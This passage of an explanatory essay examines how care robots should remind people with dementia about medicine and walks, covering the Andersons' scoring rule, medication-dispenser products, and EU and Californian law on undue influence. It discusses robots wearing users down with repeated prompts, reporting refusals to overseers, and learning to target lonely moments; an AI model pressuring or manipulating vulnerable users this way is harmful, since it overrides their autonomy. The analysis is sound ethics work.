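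The list also leaves out repetition, since it grades what a carer might say or do but not how often. "Don't you want to try?" is gentle the first time but could be wearing by the eighth. Some of the milder methods can also involve more pressure than Nordgren suggests. One example of rephrasing, which Nordgren regards as involving no pressure, is "You have always liked to do this, haven't you?" This is a leading question, and someone who cannot remember what she used to like may feel she has to agree.

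Nordgren follows the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, in giving neither past nor present wishes automatic precedence. On this view, carers should consider how strong each wish is, how much the decision matters and how distressed the person is. A robot could record what someone said last year, but it would have much more difficulty judging how upset she is this morning, or how much that should count.

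### Relational autonomy

Nordgren can accept a good deal of influence because he borrows a modest idea of autonomy from the philosopher George Agich. Agich thinks that for people who depend on others, autonomy is more about keeping a sense of who they are than about being free from interference. Similarly, according to theories of relational autonomy, people form their values and make their choices through relationships, so being influenced by others is a normal part of being autonomous.

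Kropf applies this idea to robots that care for people in the early stages of dementia. Family and friends can work out what the person would want, act on it and take responsibility for the decision. Kropf thinks robots can help with the first two by asking people what they want and then doing it or telling a nurse. They are less able to take responsibility, since a robot's explanation of what it did would only reflect its programming.

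A robot's tirelessness can also be a benefit. Kropf quotes a carer from another study who described people with dementia asking the same question a hundred times, which does not bother a robot. In this case the person repeats herself and the robot only answers, so its tirelessness puts no pressure on her.

Kropf also thinks that encouraging someone to move can support her relational autonomy, while accepting that she may be just as autonomous when she freely decides to stay in her chair. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us what the robot should do after her fifth refusal. Relational autonomy gives us a reason to reject the idea that a choice is less our own just because someone else influenced it. It also suggests asking whether the prompts reflect what she values and whether someone who knows her will take responsibility for them. A factory setting of eight prompts a day gives little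 assurance of either.

### Telling forgetting from refusing

Memory loss creates a practical problem for any robot that repeats its prompts. Suppose it is half past nine and Marie's morning tablet is still in the bottle. The robot detects the same thing whatever the reason, but the effect of another prompt would depend heavily on that reason.

| Why the tablet is still there | What another reminder would do |
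|---|---|
| She forgot it | Restore an intention she already has |
| She remembers it but cannot find the bottle | Help little, unless the robot shows her where it is |
| She has decided not to take it | Press her to change her mind |
| She refused at nine and has since forgotten refusing | Give the robot another chance to get a "yes" |

In the last case, the robot might not wear her down in the usual sense, because she may hear each prompt as if it were the first. She also could not complain that it had ignored her earlier answers.

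*Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy et al., 2025) describes a medication robot meant to give people with dementia only as much help as they need, a principle from occupational therapy. The system uses Pepper, the humanoid robot from the persuasion experiments, and the language model GPT-4o. The robot starts with a spoken reminder and, if that isn't enough, adds gestures such as pointing to the bottle. At the highest level of help, it leads the person to the medicine and talks them through opening the bottle, taking the pills and drinking some water.

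The researchers tested it on 12 healthy adults aged 18 to 64, none with dementia. Each participant looked for an empty pill bottle in a cluttered laboratory, with only spoken hints on request. After a break, they searched again with the bottle in a new place and the robot leading the way. They found it in about 30 seconds when the robot led, compared with 92 seconds with only the hints. They also rated the guided search as slightly less work (14 out of 100, against 20) and gave the system a usability score of 83 out of 100.

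The time saved is not surprising, because the researchers had marked the bottle's possible locations on the robot's map, and practice may also have helped. The test compared two fixed levels of help, so it did not show whether the robot can recognise when someone needs more.

All three levels of help suit someone who wants the tablet and cannot manage alone. Gangaraju and colleagues mention reluctance only as an "edge case" alongside distraction, both of which the language model should handle while keeping the user motivated to finish. They describe no rule for what happens after a refusal. The experiment did not test one either, and participants had little reason to refuse because the bottle they were asked to open was empty.

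The controls could make a refusal hard to notice. If the user does not confirm a step in time, the robot offers to repeat or rephrase it. To say "no" aloud, she has to press a recording button on the robot's screen, and these buttons confused even healthy participants. Someone with dementia who sat still because she did not want the medicine might therefore get more and more help with taking it.

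The simplest remedy is for the robot to ask, "Do you want to take your tablet now?" before it adds more help. The answer may be unreliable, for the reasons Nordgren gives, but the person's actions can help interpret it. If Marie takes the tablet readily once the bottle is in her hand, she had probably forgotten or mislaid it. If she pushes it away every morning for a week, she is probably refusing, even if she remembers none of the earlier mornings. The robot's record could then show a nurse that Marie has pushed the tablet away seven mornings in a row, so that someone can find out why.

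## When a robot should stop asking

Someone must decide in advance what the robot does on the eighth morning if Marie has pushed her pill away on the previous seven. A programmer could set it to stop after two attempts, or program it to weigh the harm of a missed dose against the intrusion of another prompt and decide whether to ask again. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a medication robot that works the second way.

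### Teaching a machine to accept a refusal

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) started with a doctor whose patient, a competent adult, turns down a treatment. The doctor can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind, and has duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy.

Each option gets a score from −2 to +2 on each duty. If accepting the refusal would allow severe harm that the doctor could have prevented, accepting scores −2 on harm and trying again scores +2. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, while accepting scores +2 if the doctor thinks the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if the doctor doubts that it is.

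Harm can be absent, moderate or severe, and so can the loss of benefit. The decision is either fully autonomous or not. Together, these make 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues gave a learning program the answers to four of them, based on what bioethicists generally accept.

| What the patient refuses | Why | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life | Long-standing religious belief | Accept |
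| A medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus | Untrue rumours that it is unsafe | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | He has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face | Depression and resignation | Try again |

The program derived a rule from these cases that also gave the accepted answers in the other 14. Under this rule, the doctor should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow either some preventable harm or a large loss of benefit.

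The program applies the rule by subtracting the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again. It recommends trying again if the difference is at least −2 on autonomy and either at least 1 on harm or at least 3 on benefit. A fully autonomous refusal gives a difference of −1 − 2 = −3 on autonomy, so the doctor must accept it however much harm follows. The religious patient may therefore refuse the antibiotic, even though he will probably die.

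This protection depends on keeping the duties separate. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a paper that argues for a utilitarian alternative, explains the Andersons' system by adding up the three scores for each option. For the religious patient, trying again would total 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and accepting his refusal would total −2 − 2 + 2 = −2, so the doctor would have to keep pressing him. The Andersons' own rule does not add the scores, so no benefit, however large, can override a fully autonomous refusal.

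### From the doctor to the robot

In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) describe how they programmed a version of the rule into Nao, the small humanoid robot later used in Manitoba to tell people to keep renaming files. Their Nao could find a patient, bring them their medicine, talk to them and email a human overseer.

The overseer, usually a doctor, tells the robot when the dose is due. The overseer also enters the greatest harm that missing the dose could cause and how long that harm would take to occur, along with the greatest good the dose could do and how long before that good is lost. The robot uses this information to update its scores as time passes, and it reminds the patient when reminding scores better than keeping quiet. If the patient ignores the reminder, the robot makes a similar comparison between notifying the overseer and doing nothing.

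This example uses invented numbers. A vital tablet is due at 8:00, and missing it would cause severe harm (a score of 2) within five hours. The scores rise steadily, and the robot checks them every half hour. The scores for notifying start from zero when the patient ignores the reminder. The robot treats the missed dose as less than a fully autonomous choice, so the difference on autonomy stays at −2.

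| Time | What the robot is considering | Harm score if it acts | Harm score if it doesn't | Difference | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | A reminder | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Waits |
| 9:00 | A reminder | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Waits |
| 9:30 | A reminder | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | Reminds her |
| 10:00 | Notifying the doctor | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Waits |
| 10:30 | Notifying the doctor | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Waits |
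| 11:00 | Notifying the doctor | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | Notifies the doctor |

A minor tablet might do a little good (a score of 1) and cause no harm if missed. The difference in benefit then can't exceed 1 − (−1) = 2, and the rule requires 3, so the robot never reminds her or tells anyone. That restraint is admirable if she has decided against the tablet, but if she has only forgotten it, she might have been glad of a reminder.

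The vital dose shows a more serious problem. Under the earlier rule, if the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, the difference on autonomy is −3 and the robot should do nothing all morning. But *Robot Be Good* drops the condition about autonomy. The robot should now challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Anderson and Anderson assume that the patient is a competent adult, the kind of person the earlier rule protected. The religious patient could refuse the antibiotic in front of a doctor, but if he refused it from Nao, the robot would eventually report him.

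### What the scores leave out

The four patients in the training cases differ mainly in why they refuse. A companion program that advised doctors asked them about the patient before it scored a case. The reminder robot's inputs concern only the drug, so they don't distinguish a patient who has forgotten to take it from one who has decided not to.

Asking for reasons would help, but the robot would also have to interpret them correctly. Under the 2006 criteria, pain, discomfort and irrational fear can make a decision less than fully autonomous. A careless programmer could therefore make the robot press Marie because of the very reasons she gives for staying in her chair. Pain can cloud someone's judgement, but it can also be a good reason not to walk, and the doctor or nurse has to find out which.

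"Trying again" also changed its meaning on the way from the doctor to the robot. A doctor who tries again with the man who believes the rumours can tell him that they are untrue. A robot that tries again may only repeat its reminder. And Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, write that notifying a supervisor corresponds to trying again in the doctor's case, although a patient might mind the two very differently. Marie, who tells her nurse small lies, would probably rather hear another invitation to the window than have the robot report her. (A later version of the Andersons' robot does separate them, scoring a warning at −1 for autonomy and notifying someone at −2.)

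The scores also leave out the burden of the reminders. *Robot Be Good* acknowledges that reminding a patient too often can violate autonomy, but the original scoring gives every further attempt the same −1. In the example in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, the robot reminds a patient called Edith every five minutes for two hours. The last of these 24 reminders scores no worse on autonomy than the first. Meanwhile, the harm of the missed dose keeps growing, so the case for interrupting Edith only gets stronger.

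The Andersons' method could account for the burden of repeated reminders. They expect to add duties or finer scores whenever the machine represents two cases identically but ethicists would treat them differently, and a first and a twenty-fourth reminder are surely such a pair. But the training answers would be hard to get. The Andersons think machines should act only where ethicists agree, and ethicists have no settled view on how often a robot may invite a competent woman to look at her garden. By that standard, the robot should leave the decision to people.

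Still, a major strength of the scoring is that anyone can inspect it. The Andersons published their rule, so it is easy to see that the autonomy condition is missing. The same omission would be much harder to find in a robot that had learned its schedule by maximizing the number of tablets taken.

### Alarms, missed doses and the robot's records

A designer has to decide when to give the first reminder before deciding how often to repeat it. Draper and Sorell describe a robot that works like an alarm clock. It needs no information about the person, but she may come to rely on it and lose the habit of remembering. She might also take her tablet early and then take a second one when the alarm goes off.

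A robot that speaks only after a missed dose avoids both problems, but it has to monitor her. Draper and Sorell don't think this violates her privacy, provided that she has agreed to the reminders and nobody else can see the information behind them. The robot stops once she takes the tablet, but if she refuses, the dose is still missing. Unless it has a separate way to register her refusal, it will keep prompting her, however accurately it detects missed doses.

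Other people can use the records too. In the focus groups, one Dutch professional carer liked the idea of the robot sending measurements straight to the doctor, because then patients "cannot cheat, right?" A British carer preferred to go through the printout with Marie, which seemed less invasive than a robot announcing that it had told her three times to get up and she hadn't.

Draper and Sorell side with the second carer and would require the patient's consent for such checks. They consider the objection that the robot's makers are colluding with dishonest patients if professionals can't check the records, but reply that patients without robots can exaggerate how well they follow their treatment, and that needing a robot is no reason to lose this freedom.

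They also see an advantage in the robot's indifference. A human carer who overhears a call to a betting office can't help understanding it, and may have to decide whether to tell the family. The robot has no curiosity and passes no judgement, so the concern is who can access its data. This is right, but it won't reassure Marie much if she doesn't know who has access.

Draper and Sorell make an exception for danger. If missed medicine becomes a significant threat to safety, the robot should by default raise an alarm, as most participants wanted it to do after a bad fall. That makes sense when missing a drug could kill someone within hours, but not for Marie's walks, where the harm is slow and the nurse can look at the leg.

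### Simpler rules for stopping

A fixed limit on repeats is easy to program, and Marie can check that the robot keeps to it. It also makes refusing less of a burden. When Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Robots for Families*, asked ten families to help plan a robot that gives reminders at home, the families themselves brought up how often it should repeat a reminder and how many times a day it might give the same one.

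Eight of the families then lived with the robot for four days. They generally welcomed its reminders, and parents especially liked letting it do some of the reminding for them. But interviews also revealed tensions over timing and authority. Most of the chosen routines concerned children, so the people who planned the prompts often didn't receive them. Marie, too, receives prompts that someone else planned if the nurse sets her schedule.

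A daily limit of two invitations still allows 730 a year, even if Marie refuses every one. So the robot also needs to keep count of refusals from one day to the next. After a week of them, for example, it could drop the subject until she or the nurse brings it up. The limit should also depend on what is at stake. Two reminders a day may be too few for a heart drug, while one may be enough for an invitation to look at the view from the window.

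A limit on repeated prompts can be less crude if the robot asks Marie why she refuses. If she says that walking hurts, the robot can offer to tell the nurse, and stop suggesting walks until Marie has an answer. The robot should ask why only if some answer would change what it does.

Letting a person reschedule a walk works well if she means to go but is watching television. If the robot offers only "now" and "later", though, as many phones do with software updates, she can postpone the walk for ever but never decline it. The robot has to offer "no" as well, and treat it differently from "later".

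On the family robot, reminders tied only to a time of day also appeared as a red dot on the screen, which family members could check when they liked. Marie's robot could leave a similar mark once it has used up its prompts, so that it stops asking without withdrawing the offer. A forgetful person might miss the mark, but Marie has not forgotten the window.

Some products already stop prompting and hand the matter to a human. Evondos, a Finnish company, makes a dispenser that gives out medicine in sachets and calls the person with sound and light. According to the company, if the person doesn't take the sachet within a set time, the machine locks it away and alerts the home-care staff. The time limit is a clear stopping rule, and locking the sachet away also prevents someone from taking two doses close together.

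Evondos reports that people who use its dispenser take nearly all their doses on time, but this is the company's own figure and probably comes from people who were willing to have the machine. The dispenser can detect when someone removes a sachet but not whether they swallow the tablets, so someone tired of the noise could take the sachet out and leave it on the table.

Companion robots have a less clearly defined job. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, keeps track of a user's medicines, starts conversations unprompted, and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. New York State's Office for the Aging, which has given ElliQ to hundreds of older people, reported frequent use and a large drop in loneliness. The agency was assessing its own programme. Neither result shows how people react when ElliQ repeats a suggestion they have turned down, and they might well feel more nagged even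 if they are less lonely.

Hyodol, a soft talking doll, reminds older South Koreans who live alone about meals and medicine, and can alert a carer if it senses no movement. That alert could save someone who has collapsed. But a person who hears the reminder and decides to skip lunch needs the doll to recognise a refusal, which is a different task from detecting inactivity.

Handing over to a human doesn't help if it frightens the person into complying. Marie might walk to the window just to keep her name out of the nurse's messages. For her walks, the robot could ask, "Shall I tell the nurse that you'd like to talk about this?" and send nothing if she says no. The locked sachet is easier to defend because missing the medicine may be dangerous and the user knows in advance that staff will hear about it.

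Even if Marie has an off switch for the walking prompts, it should not be the main way they stop. It makes her responsible for ending the pressure, and a tired or confused person may never use it. Fronemann, Pollmann and Loh (2021), in *Should my robot know what's best for me?*, warn that manipulation and paternalism become possible when a robot acts on its own and the user can't fully understand or influence what it does. A switch gives Marie influence, but she also needs to understand when the robot will stop if she does nothing.

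Draper and Sorell suggest letting people switch off the robot's monitoring for short, clearly defined periods, such as during a private conversation. They note that an abusive carer could force someone to do this to hide poor care. A switch that silences the prompts but leaves any agreed safety alarm running avoids most of that risk.

### What the law counts as too much

Courts and legislators have set tests for when a person asks too insistently, and these could in principle apply to a robot. One test comes from a California case. In 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime in the state. He resigned the next day, and a court later dismissed the charges. By his account, he had gone about 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment and told him that he had no time to see a lawyer and that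 the district would dismiss him publicly unless he resigned at once.

In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal rejected Odorizzi's claims of duress and fraud but allowed him to argue undue influence, which it described as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Draper and Sorell's worry about wearing someone down is almost the same, so the law already has a term for pressure that goes beyond persuasion but isn't a threat.

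The court listed signs of such "overpersuasion", including raising the matter at an unusual time, settling it in an unusual place, insisting that the person finish it at once, using several persuaders against one person, and leaving that person without advisers. One sign is not enough, and the person must also be in a weakened state. Marie's robot is alone, polite and in no hurry, so its prompting would almost certainly not count as overpersuasion. The doctrine is also for undoing agreements, so it offers no remedy for a walk Marie has already taken. The doctrine would matter more if a nurse, a relative and the robot all pressed an exhausted Marie to sign a new care contract that evening.

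Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a trader acts aggressively if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead to a purchase or similar decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Courts must consider the timing, location, nature and persistence of the practice. The directive bans some conduct outright, such as refusing to leave a consumer's home when asked, or making persistent and unwanted sales approaches by telephone, email or other remote media.

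A robot that kept urging Marie to upgrade her subscription could easily fall under these rules, and a court could take her age or infirmity into account if the company should have foreseen that it made her vulnerable. The same robot could ask her to walk to the window just as often without breaching them, because that is not a commercial decision. The law therefore protects her better from a persistent salesman than from a persistent carer. This makes some sense, since the carer is at least trying to help her, but she may find the pestering just as unpleasant.

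The EU's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act still allows lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation, if it follows medical standards, including consent where those standards require it.

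The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion in guidelines published that February. One example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The chatbot falls outside the ban because the Commission does not consider the discomfort of quitting to be significant harm. By that reasoning, a robot that wore Marie down until she took short, safe walks would also fall outside it.

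A robot that learned to approach Marie when she was loneliest would come closer to breaching the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, and closer still if its makers could foresee that a frightened woman might fall and break a hip while hurrying to please it. But software that only follows a timetable written by a programmer may not count as an AI system under the Act. The simplest form of repeated prompting, a timer that asks Marie to come to the window every hour whatever she answers, could therefore fall outside the Act.
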